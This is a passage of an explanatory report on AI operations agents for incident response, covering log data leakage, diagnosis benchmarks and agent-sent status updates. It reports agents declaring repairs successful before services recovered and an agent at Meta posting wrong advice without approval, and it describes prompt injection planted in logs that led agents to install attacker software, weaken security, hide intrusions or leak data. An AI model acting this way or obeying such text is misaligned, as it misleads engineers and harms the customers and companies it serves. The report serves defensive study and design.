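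Before the shop had an agent, only engineers with access to the log system could see a password leaked into the logs. When the agent reads that log line, the text goes to the model provider, an outside company, as part of the context. The agent's own activity record may keep a copy. If the agent quotes the line in its summary, it also appears in the team's chat, where contractors and other departments may see it and where it may stay for years. The shop may then have to find and delete the password in the log system, the provider's systems, the activity record and the chat.

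Blocking access to Kubernetes secrets doesn't help here because the password is in an ordinary log. The better remedy is to stop programs from logging such data, but that depends on every developer, so the tool should also remove sensitive values before the model sees them. It can find card numbers and common kinds of access key fairly easily because they have recognisable formats, but it may miss a password that a customer typed into the wrong box, because that looks like any other word.

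Records of the agent's work need the same care. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that they contain identifiers, labels and hashes (short codes computed from the data) with pointers to the original text, because storing everything is expensive at scale. This also avoids making another copy of any private data the agent has read. An investigator with the right permissions can follow the pointers while the original logs exist.

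### Instructions hidden in log text

Programs often log text from outsiders, such as the username in a failed login, which exposes an agent that reads the logs to prompt injection.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, tested whether an attacker who could reach only an application's public interface could get an operations agent to choose a harmful repair. (AIOps is the industry term for using AI in IT operations.) The harmful repairs were installing software from an attacker's source, reverting to a version with known security holes, and weakening a security setting. They tested each repair on three demonstration applications, with two agent designs and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for 180 trials, and counted an attack as successful if the agent's repair was the one the attacker wanted.

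The attacks succeeded 90% of the time on average, with rates of 96% for GPT-4o and 84% for GPT-4.1. The rate was lowest, at 82%, for a hotel-booking application in which an outsider could influence only the web addresses recorded in traces. The researchers also tried ten well-known prompt-injection phrases in place of their own text, on the setup that had been easiest to attack. None worked, and the agent identified more than half of the attempts as malicious. The successful attacks looked like a plausible diagnosis of the fault, so a filter for suspicious commands is likely to miss them.

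An engineer who must approve the agent's actions might miss these attacks too. The agents often filled out the false diagnosis with true details that the attacker had not supplied, such as the exact version of the web server in use. An engineer who checked the version would find it correct and might then trust the rest of the diagnosis.

Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, tested eight models from seven companies on 32 attacks planted in cloud logs and similar records. Shah ran each attack five times on each model, and the test software intercepted dangerous commands instead of running them. When instructed to investigate and fix problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 issued the planted command in 0% of trials, the lowest rate, and Llama 3.3 70B in 86.2%, the highest. GPT-4o's rate was 52.5%, well below its rate in the earlier experiment, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Shah counted only exact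 copies of the planted command, whereas Pasquini and colleagues also counted recommendations and adapted their attack text to each application.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0% because it never issued the planted command, but in 19% of trials it issued another command that the test classed as dangerous. The test identified these using simple text patterns that nobody had validated, so some of the commands may have been reasonable.

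Shah then told the models to report their findings and not to carry out any fixes. Seven of them issued the planted command in fewer than 2% of trials, but Llama still did so in 30%. An instruction in the prompt is therefore useful but can't replace a limit on tools. Microsoft's security filter caught one of the 32 attacks and Google's caught none, although both recognised the same text outside a log.

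The experiment also included ten records with no attack in them, some of which described repairs that engineers had already completed. When asked to investigate and fix, Llama issued dangerous commands in 44% of trials on these records and Claude Opus 4.6 in 18%. An agent can make a harmful change after reading a log that contains no attack, because it mistakes a description of an old repair for advice. Operations agents routinely search runbooks and records of past incidents, which consist largely of such descriptions.

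The data an agent reads can also contain planted text. *TriFleetRCA* (2026), a small test of a diagnosis agent, included a poisoned runbook and a guard that looked for known attack patterns. According to the paper's limitations section, the guard matched one obviously worded attack and would miss a subtler version.

Shah recommends giving a debugging agent only tools that read, so that planted text can't make it change anything. The agent can still mislead people. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested a model with no tools that labelled security logs, summarised them or recommended a response. Averaged over all attacks and tasks, planted text succeeded in 26.6% of cases without defences and 11.8% with the strongest defence. Summarising was the most vulnerable task. One kind of attack made the model omit or play down an intrusion in 96% of summaries, and in 38% when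 the model had to use a fixed form. These results come from artificial logs and one small, older model, GPT-4o mini, but they show why an engineer shouldn't close an incident solely because the agent's summary describes normal traffic.

### Masking what outsiders can write

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, that relies on the regular structure of logs. For example, error messages about an unknown username differ only in the time and the name. Before the agent goes into service, AIOpsShield sends marked test inputs to the application and checks where the marks appear in logs, metrics and traces. For each place, it creates a template that separates the program's text from text supplied by an outsider.

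During an incident, the defence replaces the outsider's text with a placeholder such as "User#12" before the agent reads it. The same name always gets the same placeholder, so the agent can still see that one user failed to log in forty times. The original log stays unchanged, and engineers can read it. The defence also keeps names and other personal details that customers enter out of the model's context, but it does not remove a database password that a program prints by itself.

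The three applications needed between 12 and 132 templates. When the researchers repeated their attacks with the defence in place, none succeeded, and they report that the agents did their normal tasks as well as before. But the test favoured the defence because its setup used the same scanning software as the attack, so any place the software overlooked would have been neither attacked nor protected. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker might find such a place, and that some logs have too little structure for a template. They expect the defender to have the advantage of being able to read the application's code.

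### Reading and then sending

An agent can leak customers' records to an outsider only if it can both read private data and send data outside the company. If it can do both, text planted in a log may cause it to send the records to an attacker, even though either ability would be acceptable alone. *Log-To-Leak* (2026) reports that planted text got agents to pass data out through a logging tool in 63% to 100% of attempts across 18 pairings of models and MCP servers.

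A tool that fetches web pages can also send data, because a website's owner sees each address requested, and an address can contain information. Under a rule that sorts tools into reading and writing, fetching would count as reading, so the agent could fetch any page without approval.

Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard that tracks what the agent has read during a session. Once the agent has read data, the guard asks for approval before any call that could send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list. They worked out where different rules would have paused the agent in 2,158 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. Of these, 1,209 were ordinary runs and 949 were runs in which the benchmark had planted an attack. All the runs came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

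| Rule for asking approval | Harmful actions stopped, of 29 | Approval requests in ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only for high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask for every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Track what the session has read | 29 | 1,904 |
| The same, but treat web pages as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

The session guard stopped 11 more harmful actions than the plain rule about writes, but it also made nine more approval requests. It stopped those 11 only because it treats web access as a possible way to send data, as the last row shows, and all of them come from one group of tasks set in a workplace chat system. The planted attack achieved its goal in 47 runs, but the figure of 29 includes only the runs in which the researchers could link it to a particular action. They didn't run the agent again with the guard in place, so the results don't show what the agent would have done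 after a refusal.

The benchmarks covered office work and customer service, where an agent may send something before it has read anything private. An operations agent starts every incident by reading. If the list of approved destinations were empty, as it was in the replay, the guard would stop the agent from adding even a note to the incident ticket without approval. In operations, the guard therefore amounts to a simpler rule that the agent may send to approved destinations and must ask before sending anywhere else. How well this works depends on who can read what arrives at each approved destination.

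### Conditions for reading without approval

The shop can let its agent read without approval if it limits which data the agent can reach, removes sensitive values and text written by outsiders, caps query size, and restricts where the agent can send information. Each limit also takes away something the agent might need for a diagnosis.

An agent should be able to read data from the systems likely to cause a fault. In Meesala's example, a new release of the inventory service slowed down checkout, so an agent that could read only checkout's logs would have missed the cause. It would be sensible to give the agent access to checkout, the services it calls and the list of recent releases, but not to the payroll system in the same cluster. Cloud products don't always allow such precise limits. Microsoft notes that customers can't remove individual permissions from its agent, only whole resource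 groups, so how well they can limit its access depends on how they grouped their resources.

Redaction can hide the cause of a fault. If checkout crashes whenever a customer's surname contains an apostrophe, an agent that sees only "User#12" can't find the pattern. The agent could still report that checkout crashes every time for certain users, and an engineer could look up their names in the original log. The redaction tool could also describe the hidden value, for example by giving its length and whether it contains unusual characters.

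Query limits can lead an agent to false conclusions if it isn't told that its results are incomplete. Suppose a log tool returns only the newest 500 of 40,000 matching lines. If the errors began at midnight but those 500 lines cover only the last two minutes, the agent may conclude that the errors just started and blame the wrong release. The tool should report the total number of matches and the time of the earliest one, so the agent can tell when the errors began without retrieving every line. If the agent needs a month of logs, it can ask an engineer, who should see the estimated size and cost of the search before approving it.

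The list of destinations can be limited to the incident ticket, the team's private channel and the model provider. Everything the agent reads goes to the provider, so the shop's contract should settle how long the provider keeps the data and whether it may train on it. General web access should stay off, though the shop could keep copies of the documentation the agent needs on an internal site. The agent wouldn't see a vendor's latest outage notice, so an engineer would have to look it up.

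## How useful is an agent that may only investigate?

An agent that can't change anything can still do much of the work in an incident. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that were free to repair live Kubernetes systems. Read-only commands made up 60% to 72% of their tool calls, and the agents typically ran 19 to 28 of these commands before first attempting a repair. A read-only agent can do this investigation and leave the repair to an engineer. How much that helps depends on how often its diagnosis is right, how much time it saves, and what a tired engineer does with a wrong diagnosis.

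### From the alert to a proposed fix

In the checkout incident, the agent starts by gathering signals. Google has a read-only system for this step, AI Alert, which Papapanagiotou and colleagues say typically has about two minutes to finish. It queries monitoring data, logs, recent changes and a map of service dependencies in parallel, then attaches its findings to the alert with links to the source data. The findings should be ready by the time the engineer reaches the desk. A team that copies this design should still wake the engineer at once and add the findings later, because a two-minute delay matters in a full outage.

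As before, the agent finds one pod close to its memory limit and no recent release, and the runbooks and past incidents suggest a memory leak. Other faults can also make a single pod slow, so the agent works out what it would see if each were the cause, then checks for it.

| Possible cause | What the agent would see | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| The pod's program leaks memory | Memory climbs while the number of requests stays level | Memory has climbed since midnight and requests are level |
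| The load balancer overloads this pod | This pod gets more requests than the others | It gets a tenth of the requests, like the others |
| The pod's machine is failing | Other programs on that machine are slow too | They run normally |
| The database is slow | All ten pods are slow | Nine respond normally |

All of these tests are read-only. The agent then sends the engineer a short message with the likely cause, the share of customers affected, links to the graphs, the causes it has ruled out, and the restart the runbook recommends. The engineer can decide whether to restart after looking at one graph.

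Some hypotheses are hard to test without changing something. If the agent suspects a new feature, the quickest test may be to switch it off for a few customers. In SREGym, agents whose first diagnosis was wrong still repaired the failure 22% to 62% of the time. Some recognised the symptom and applied the usual remedy without understanding the cause. Others tried a change, saw that the failure persisted and formed a new hypothesis. A read-only agent can learn from failed repairs only if an engineer makes the changes.

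### How the search over runbooks and past incidents works

A keyword search for "checkout memory" would miss a runbook titled "Payment page runs out of heap", even though it describes the same fault. Many agents therefore search by meaning. An embedding model converts each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The shop would do this in advance for all its runbooks and incident reports and store the results in a database built for such comparisons. Papapanagiotou's co-authors Malesevic and Heiser describe Google's AI Insights, which extracts lessons from known incidents and makes them available to agents in this way.

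During an incident, the search has three steps. First, the embedding model converts the agent's description of the fault into a list of numbers. Second, the database retrieves the stored passages with the closest lists. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum we get by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two lists when drawn as arrows. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

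The third step is ranking. Comparing lists of numbers is fast enough to do for every stored passage, but it measures relevance only crudely. The search might therefore retrieve 20 passages and have a slower model compare each one with the fault description. It can also favour recent documents or those about the same service. The best few passages go into the agent's context, and the agent uses them to form its hypothesis. Engineers call the whole process retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

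### How the search goes wrong

Incidents with similar descriptions can have different causes. Suppose the shop has two old reports that both begin "checkout returns errors, memory high". In one, a single pod leaked memory. In the other, a sale brought in so many customers that all ten pods ran short of memory, and restarting them one at a time made the shortage worse. The number of affected pods is the important difference, but it may barely change the similarity score. *TSGuard* (2025), which proposes a diagnosis system for cloud AI workloads, describes reliance on this kind of search as "a primary source of diagnostic errors". The agent should treat an old incident as a source of hypotheses and test them against current data. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud-OpsBench*, found that past experience could improve diagnosis, but that the gains differed between models, systems and ways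 of reusing the experience.

Runbooks also go out of date. If the shop's runbook names a memory metric that a developer renamed in March, the agent's query returns nothing, and the agent may conclude that memory is normal. Engineers often leave such errors in place because they have more urgent work. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) describes a company where managers expected on-call engineers to update documentation after incidents but didn't enforce it, and live problems came first. The researchers gave eight engineers an agent that drafted corrections for them to review. Google also has agents that revise playbooks based on how people use them during incidents. Review is important because a wrong diagnosis in a runbook will turn up in later searches as trusted advice.

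Missing dependency data can stop an investigation before it reaches the fault. Wang and colleagues describe a ticket-booking application in which payments fail. The agent has to look up the payment service's dependencies, pick out the order service and read its logs, which show a database rejecting all writes. Without the list of dependencies, an agent has no obvious reason to look there. *Causely* (2026), a software company's benchmark of its own product, reports that root-cause accuracy rose from 75% to 100% when the agent received the company's data on dependencies and causes. A vendor's own test is weak evidence for the size of the gain, but some gain is plausible.

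### Time saved at Google

Papapanagiotou and colleagues measure the benefit by mean time to mitigation (MTTM), the average time from the start of an incident until users stop being harmed. In an A/B test, MTTM was 10% lower for incidents where Google's system gave engineers an AI-generated hypothesis about the cause than for incidents where it didn't.

Google also reports a reduction of about 44% from its Investigation Dashboards. For each incident, these put the relevant graphs, similar past incidents and playbook content on one page and run automated checks written by product teams. The figure covers only "supported incidents", which may be easier to diagnose than the rest, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't say what they compared these incidents with. The dashboards also let engineers launch a fix from a playbook, so some of the reduction may come from faster repairs.

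The 10% figure is therefore the better estimate of what investigation alone achieves. Google reported both figures for its own tools and didn't give the number of incidents or a margin of error. Smaller companies might gain more or less, depending on how good their monitoring is and how well their engineers already know the system.

### How often agents find the cause

SREGym contains 90 problems. For each one, Clark and colleagues start an application on Kubernetes with simulated customer traffic and introduce a fault, such as a wrong network port or a failing disk. The agent submits a written diagnosis and then tries to repair the system. A language model grades the diagnosis with nine yes-or-no questions, and its verdicts matched a human expert's in 95% of a sample of 100. Software checks whether the application has recovered.

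Every agent attempted each problem three times. Clark and colleagues also ran the tests with noise, meaning brief disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as another pod restarting. Stratus is a research agent built for operations, and Claude Code and Codex are coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | With noise | Successful repair | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
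| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 62.6% | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 59.3% | 63.7% | 61.9% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 38.1% | 40.4% | 41.9% |

Noise made every agent's diagnoses worse. The agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the fault, and in several cases they found evidence of the real cause but dismissed it because it didn't fit. They also rarely looked below the application. When the fault was a disk that intermittently failed to return data, Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application's code in every run and never proposed checking the disk.

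*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 20 repair tasks in live systems. The best configuration, GPT-6 Astra at one of its higher effort settings, passed about 64% of the time. The benchmark grades only the repair, so it doesn't measure how often the agents diagnosed the fault correctly. Across all models, the agents made every change in the reference solution in 55% of runs, but only 59% of those runs passed. In about half of the runs that made every change but still failed, the agent had declared success before the service recovered. An engineer who applies an agent's proposed fix should therefore keep watching the error rate afterwards.

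A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a good proposal. Fu and colleagues cite *R2Act*, a 2026 evaluation by Qi and colleagues, in which 39.5% to 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents still got an invalid recovery action.

The closest test of a read-only agent is *ITBench-AA* (2026), which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis developed with IBM. In each of its 59 tasks, the model searches a saved copy of an incident's logs, metrics and settings, then names the parts of the system that caused the incident. In one task, customers can't reach a shop's front end, and the model has to find the network rule that blocks access. A model that misses any true cause scores zero for that attempt. If it finds them all, its score is the share of its answers that are true causes, so naming both true causes and two wrong ones earns 50%.

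When the benchmark launched in May, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 47%. In the later standings in Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, GPT-5.6 Sol is first with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6%. The original *ITBench* (2025) reported that agents resolved 11.4% of its reliability scenarios, but it scored them differently, so the gap doesn't measure progress. The May results show that longer investigations aren't necessarily better. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns per task and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46%. Models that investigated longer tended to add symptoms to their list of causes.

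Wang and colleagues checked whether agents had gathered the evidence for their answers. In one of their 754 recorded cases, a Kubernetes service has no pods to send traffic to because it selects only pods labelled "production" and its pods lack that label. To confirm this, an agent has to check both the label the service requires and the labels on the pods. An agent that checks only the service might still guess the right cause. GPT-5 named the right cause in 68% of cases on each of two test applications, but nearly half of those correct answers lacked complete evidence. An engineer can't easily tell a guess from a confirmed diagnosis unless the agent lists its checks.

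### AWS's 94% accuracy

AWS advertises a much higher figure. When it released its DevOps Agent to all customers, it announced that "customers and partners" in the preview had reported 94% root-cause accuracy. The announcement doesn't include the number of incidents, a definition of a correct answer or who judged the answers. InfoQ's *AWS Announces General Availability of DevOps Agent for Automated Incident Investigation* repeats the figure without explaining how it was measured.

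The figure could be right, because accuracy depends heavily on the mix of incidents. In Cloud-OpsBench, several models diagnosed about 90% of the easy faults in one application, such as a pod that can't download its program. On the hard faults in the other application, which slow services down without leaving a clear error, the best model diagnosed 29% and several diagnosed none. A customer with mostly easy incidents could see accuracy above 90%. Customers might also have counted only investigations in which the agent reached an answer.

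AWS's individual examples have a similar weakness. Western Governors University resolved one disruption in 28 minutes with the agent's help, against an estimated two hours without it. Nobody can observe how long that disruption would have lasted without the agent, and one success doesn't show how often the agent fails. The shop could get a more useful number by running the agent on the shop's past incidents, with the postmortems hidden, and comparing its answers with the causes that engineers confirmed.

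### When a wrong diagnosis misleads the engineer

A read-only agent can prolong an outage by leading an engineer to fix the wrong thing. In Causely's benchmark, someone asked Codex for the root cause of an incident that didn't exist. It found old connection errors in a checkout service's logs, linked them to a pod that had restarted 74 minutes earlier, and produced a plausible explanation. An engineer who gets such an explanation at 3 a.m. may look for evidence that supports it and stop considering other causes (anchoring). If the real fault is the inventory service's shortened timeout, the engineer could spend twenty minutes restarting healthy checkout pods.

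Whether the agent saves time overall depends on how quickly the engineer can discover its mistakes. Suppose a correct diagnosis saves ten minutes and a wrong one adds twenty. An agent that is right 63% of the time, like the best one in SREGym with noise, would then lengthen incidents by about a minute on average. If the engineer can disprove a wrong diagnosis in three minutes, the same agent shortens them by about five. These times are invented, and SREGym's faults are probably harder than a typical night's, but the comparison shows why the agent's message should be easy to check.

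Designers have tried several ways to make checking easier. Google's hypotheses come with suggested verification steps and links to the relevant graphs or logs. Messages in *ARGUS* (2026), a diagnosis agent for Kubernetes, include a confidence label, the source of each piece of evidence and a summary of the kinds of evidence the agent consulted. *JustDiag!* (2026) also shows alternative causes and warns that engineers who trust automated diagnosis too much could still spread its errors.

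Links help only if the engineer opens them, and a false diagnosis can still pass a quick check if some of its details are true, as Pasquini and colleagues found with planted log text. A confidence label is useful only if diagnoses marked "high" are right much more often than those marked "low", which a company can check against its postmortems. A list of alternatives takes longer to read. Google's system deliberately gives "a single, credible lead", which suits a hurried engineer but may encourage anchoring. The shop's agent could instead give its leading hypothesis, the strongest alternative and one observation that would distinguish them. For the leaking pod, that observation might be a graph showing whether the other nine pods are also slow.

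There is little direct evidence on how often agents mislead incident responders. *JustDiag!* warns about this risk but doesn't test it. *ARGUS* interviewed six engineers about how useful and convenient they found the agent, but those interviews can't establish how they would have handled a wrong diagnosis. The benchmarks test agents without people. Google's A/B test did involve working engineers. Its average time saving of 10% should include incidents with wrong hypotheses, so the correct ones probably saved more time than the wrong ones wasted, though a few incidents could still have become much longer. A direct test would give engineers some deliberately wrong diagnoses in simulated outages and compare their results with those of engineers working alone.

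The agent must also be able to report that it hasn't found a cause, or that there is no incident. When Google's AI Operator can't identify the cause, it hands over to an engineer and posts its full investigation history. At the shop, a message that rules out the database, the machine and recent releases, with a link to the evidence for each, would save the engineer three checks without suggesting a cause.

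## Should an agent post status updates on its own?

A status update changes what people believe and do, even though it changes nothing on the servers. Suppose the agent posts at 03:10 that checkout has recovered when it hasn't. The support desk tells customers to try again, some of them order twice, and the database team goes back to bed. Deleting the post at 03:15 doesn't undo any of this. As Waghmare and Sufi point out, readers may still know what a deleted public message contained. The agent can only send a correction, which will miss some of the people who read the first message.

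### Six channels, from a ticket note to a regulator

The damage from a wrong message depends mainly on who receives it.

| Channel | Who gets it | What a wrong message costs | Does a correction repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note on the incident record | The engineers on the incident | Minutes spent on the wrong cause | Usually, if they see it before they act |
| Team chat | Engineers, and often managers and support staff | Several people follow the wrong lead, and support may repeat it to customers | Mostly, though copies elsewhere stay wrong |
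| Page | One on-call engineer | Lost sleep, and less trust in the next page | No |
| Email to customers | Everyone on the list | Repeated orders, refund claims, needless worry | Partly, since some people read only the first email |
| Public status page | Anyone, including journalists and other companies' software | The same, plus damage to the shop's reputation | Partly, since screenshots remain |
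| Notice to a regulator | A public authority | A false statement on an official record | Formally, but the original stays on file |

Paging differs from the other channels because a missed page can let an outage run until morning, which is worse than losing an hour's sleep to a false alarm. The agent should therefore be free to page people, with a limit on repeats. It should get approval before notifying a regulator, however. EU data-protection law generally gives a company 72 hours to report a breach of personal data, so the agent gains almost nothing by sending the report without approval.

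### Why the classifications disagree

Under Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, a message meant for outsiders is rated R4, so an agent never sends it on its own. A company can't lower that rating as long as sending the message discloses information.

Industry lists are more permissive. TigerOps, a vendor, says its agent autonomously posts updates to Slack, PagerDuty, Jira and incident.io, while repairs go through approval gates. Agentic AI Wiki's *DevOps & SRE Agents* even counts posting a ranked hypothesis as something a "read-only" agent does.

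The sources mostly agree when internal and external updates are considered separately. TigerOps describes its updates as a way to keep the customer's own team informed, and the wiki's hypothesis goes to an engineer. The R4 rule applies to updates sent to outsiders. Google's practice is harder to classify, because Malesevic and Heiser list managing "internal and external incident communications" among its agents' jobs but don't say whether a person approves the external ones.

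Messages sent as a side effect of another action are harder to rate. Waghmare and Sufi rate them by the change that caused them, so adding two pods stays reversible even if the tool also posts a line in the team's chat. Closing a customer's ticket also looks harmless, since anyone can reopen it, but many ticket systems then email the customer that the problem is fixed. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the boundary between intended disclosure and incidental notification needs clearer guidance. The shop could treat any action that emails a customer as an external message, whatever its main purpose.

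### Microsoft's automatic notices to customers

Microsoft already automates the kind of message to outsiders that the R4 rule allows only people to send. Microsoft's *Meet Brain, the AI system behind Azure reliability* describes software that monitors the company's cloud platform, declares outages and notifies the affected customers. Over the past year, it sent automatic notices for a "substantial majority" of outages in the services connected to it, and these went out faster than manual notices. The practice predates today's agents, as Microsoft reported in 2020 that automatic notices had made up more than half of its outage communications in the previous quarter.

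Microsoft's *Communication philosophy* sets a goal of notifying every affected customer within 15 minutes. The company considers this impossible for people alone because Azure has hundreds of services in more than 80 regions, and each notice has to reach the right customers. Delay also harms customers, who may spend the time debugging an application that works. Microsoft reports that 90% of Azure services now deliver alerts within 10 minutes, and it guarantees alerts from the rest within 60.

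Automatic notices to customers can evidently become routine, but Microsoft gives no figure for how many were wrong. Their content is also narrow. For each service or resource, Brain produces a health state, severity, impact and reason in a standard vocabulary. A language model that writes its own explanation from log text can make many more kinds of mistake. The shop also has less need for such speed, because it has one status page and an engineer who reaches the desk in four minutes can approve a draft well within fifteen.

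### False recoveries and guesses

Agents tend to announce success too early, as Fu and colleagues found in their repair tests. In the checkout incident, a restart would clear the errors at once even if the new pod had started leaking in the same way. A false "resolved" can do more harm than no message because engineers stop working on the incident and support staff stop warning customers.

If the agent states a guess about the cause of a problem as fact, it can mislead outsiders as well as engineers. For example, posting "our payment provider is failing" on a public status page could start a dispute with a company that did nothing wrong.

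An internal message can do serious damage, as an incident at Meta shows, although that message was technical advice and not a status update. According to The Information, an engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum, and the agent posted its answer there without approval. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and exposed company and user data to staff who weren't authorized to see it. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that the exposure lasted over two hours and that Meta gave it the second-highest severity rating. Meta confirmed the incident but said that "no user data was mishandled".

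A person changed the permissions after reading the agent's post, so limiting the agent's tools for making changes would not have prevented the exposure. An internal post that recommends a risky command therefore deserves more caution than one that reports an error rate, even when both go to the same channel.

### Messages that reach the wrong readers

An agent that quotes private data from a log exposes it to everyone who can read the message, and the agent or the person who set it up may be wrong about who that is.

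In ServiceNow, a widely used ticket system, customers can see comments but not work notes, according to USC's staff guide *Comments and work notes*. AWS's *Connecting ServiceNow* says the AWS DevOps Agent posts its findings, suspected causes and summaries to an incident's "comments" as it investigates. This may be harmless for an alert from a monitoring tool, since no customer is attached to it. If customers can open tickets that start an investigation, the team should check which field the agent writes to.

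The audience for an agent's updates can also change after setup. PagerDuty, which sends alerts to on-call engineers, can copy its notes into ServiceNow. In *How to Sync PagerDuty Incident Notes to ServiceNow Additional Comments*, a 2025 forum question, a user asked how to send these notes to the field that requesters see instead of the staff-only field. After that change, an agent that had been writing for colleagues would be writing for customers, without any change to the agent. Software faults can have the same result. Atlassian's *A Customer Notification was sent from an internal comment* describes a customer being notified about a comment that a support worker had marked as internal.

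Messages in a private chat may still become public. The GSA, a US federal agency, tells staff that it may have to release Slack messages under freedom-of-information law.

### Duplicate pages and alert fatigue

Operations teams already get far more alerts than they can read. *AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai et al., 2026) examined nine days of alerts from more than 200 systems at a large internet company. Over 70% of the systems produced at least 200 alerts a minute on average, or 288,000 a day. Some produced tens of thousands a day without any failure. The causes included overly sensitive thresholds, several rules checking for the same fault, and scheduled restarts that set off a burst of alerts every night. An agent that posted a message for each alert would give teams even more to read.

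The best measurements of how people respond to notifications come from medicine. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) covers 112 clinicians who received about 1.3 million reminders, such as to offer a vaccine, from their record system over three and a half years. A clinician's likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder per patient visit, and by 10% for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. Clinicians with an above-average share of repeats accepted 17.0% of reminders, compared with 25.4% for the rest.

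The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference. Acceptance of six new reminders didn't decline over time either, although an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite found a decline for another kind of alert. If engineers respond similarly, a team would gain more by removing repeated alerts than by changing how old alerts look.

Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another and didn't vary the number of reminders experimentally, so something else about the clinicians with many reminders may explain part of the difference. Ignoring a reminder can also be the right decision. However, other hospital research is consistent with their findings. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerting. Staff in some of them ignored alarms or switched them off.

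### Messages that start other software

An agent's status updates can also trigger automated rules. AWS's instructions for ServiceNow include a sample rule that notifies the agent whenever a ticket is created, updated or deleted. The agent's own comment updates the ticket, so it could trigger the rule again. The sample marks each event as a creation or an update, so the agent could ignore updates, but AWS doesn't say there whether it does. Anyone who copies the rule should limit it to new tickets or exclude the agent's own changes.

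Such chains can include several agents. AWS announced in *What's new* in September 2026 that customers can have an event from a connected tool start a custom agent, which they define. One agent's ticket could then start another agent, whose message could start a third.

A false notice sent outside the company can directly trigger changes in running systems. Microsoft describes customers whose Azure alerts go to automation instead of a person. If that automation moves traffic to another region whenever the provider reports an outage, a false notice causes an unnecessary and possibly expensive move.

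### Controls on what the agent sends

The safest updates consist of measurements. Just before posting, the program around the model can query the error rate and the number of healthy pods and put both into a fixed template. It can also block the word "resolved" until the error rate has been normal for fifteen minutes. The model then writes only the line about the suspected cause, which the template marks as unconfirmed. If a fault doesn't fit the template, the agent can post the measurements and leave the explanation to an engineer.

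The agent should draft status updates for customers, and a named person, usually the communications lead, should publish them. Similarly, according to AWS's *Autonomous incident response*, an engineer reviews the agent's investigation summary, chooses a severity and submits the case to AWS support.

The shop could make one exception. If many checkout requests are failing and nobody has answered the page after ten minutes, the agent could publish a message that a person approved in advance: "Some customers may see errors at checkout. We are investigating." It includes no cause or promise, so publishing it by mistake would do little harm.

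To reduce duplicates, the AWS agent compares each new incident with investigations from roughly the previous 20 minutes. If two seem related, it links them and posts its reasoning to the ticket and to Slack, so ten alerts about checkout can lead to one investigation. But it could mistakenly link a separate database failure to the checkout incident, and then nobody would wake the database team. Engineers can unlink incidents, but they have to notice the mistake first. Any limit on pages should therefore let through alerts about more serious harm than the last one reported.

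Yu and colleagues filter alerts before a language model reads them, because a model would be too slow and expensive to read them all. Their system adds an artificial alert that fires every minute and looks for real alerts that keep appearing alongside it, since an alert that is almost always on is probably noise. In tests on four services at one company, the filter removed 94.8% of alerts. The system also uses language models to propose better alert rules, but engineers accepted only 375 of 1,174 proposals. An agent should therefore get approval before rewriting the rules that decide who gets paged.

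Labelling an agent's messages lets readers know that no person has checked them. According to AWS's *Slack integration*, every Slack message from its FinOps Agent, which analyses cloud spending, includes a line that identifies the task behind the message and links to the source. Readers may still not follow the link.

AWS treats messages as much less risky than changes. Its DevOps Agent can't create or modify resources unless the customer turns that ability on. Custom agents can send progress notifications without extra configuration, according to AWS's *Document history*, although AWS had earlier listed sending messages as outside their scope. The agent posts only to channels the customer has connected, according to Slack's *AWS DevOps Agent*. But a custom agent's system prompt (its standing instructions) determines what it sends, so the software that delivers the messages has to enforce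 any firm limit, such as one message every ten minutes.

### A bad and a good update for the checkout fault

A bad message in the team's chat might read:

> Checkout is down because of a memory leak in last night's release. We restarted the service and the issue is resolved. The first affected customer was Jane Marsh, order 20931.

Nine of the ten pods work, so checkout isn't down. The shop's last release was on Tuesday. The agent restarted one pod, not the service, and hasn't checked whether the errors stopped. Nobody in the channel needs the customer's name.

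A better message, sent before any repair, would be:

> The operations agent posted this message automatically at 03:06. No person has checked it. About 10% of checkout requests are failing. One of ten pods is at 97% of its memory limit, and the other nine respond normally. A memory leak in that pod is a possible cause, but this is unconfirmed. The agent has changed nothing and has paged the on-call engineer. It will post the next update at 03:20, or sooner if the error rate changes.

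For the status page, the agent would leave out the pods and the suspected cause and write a draft:

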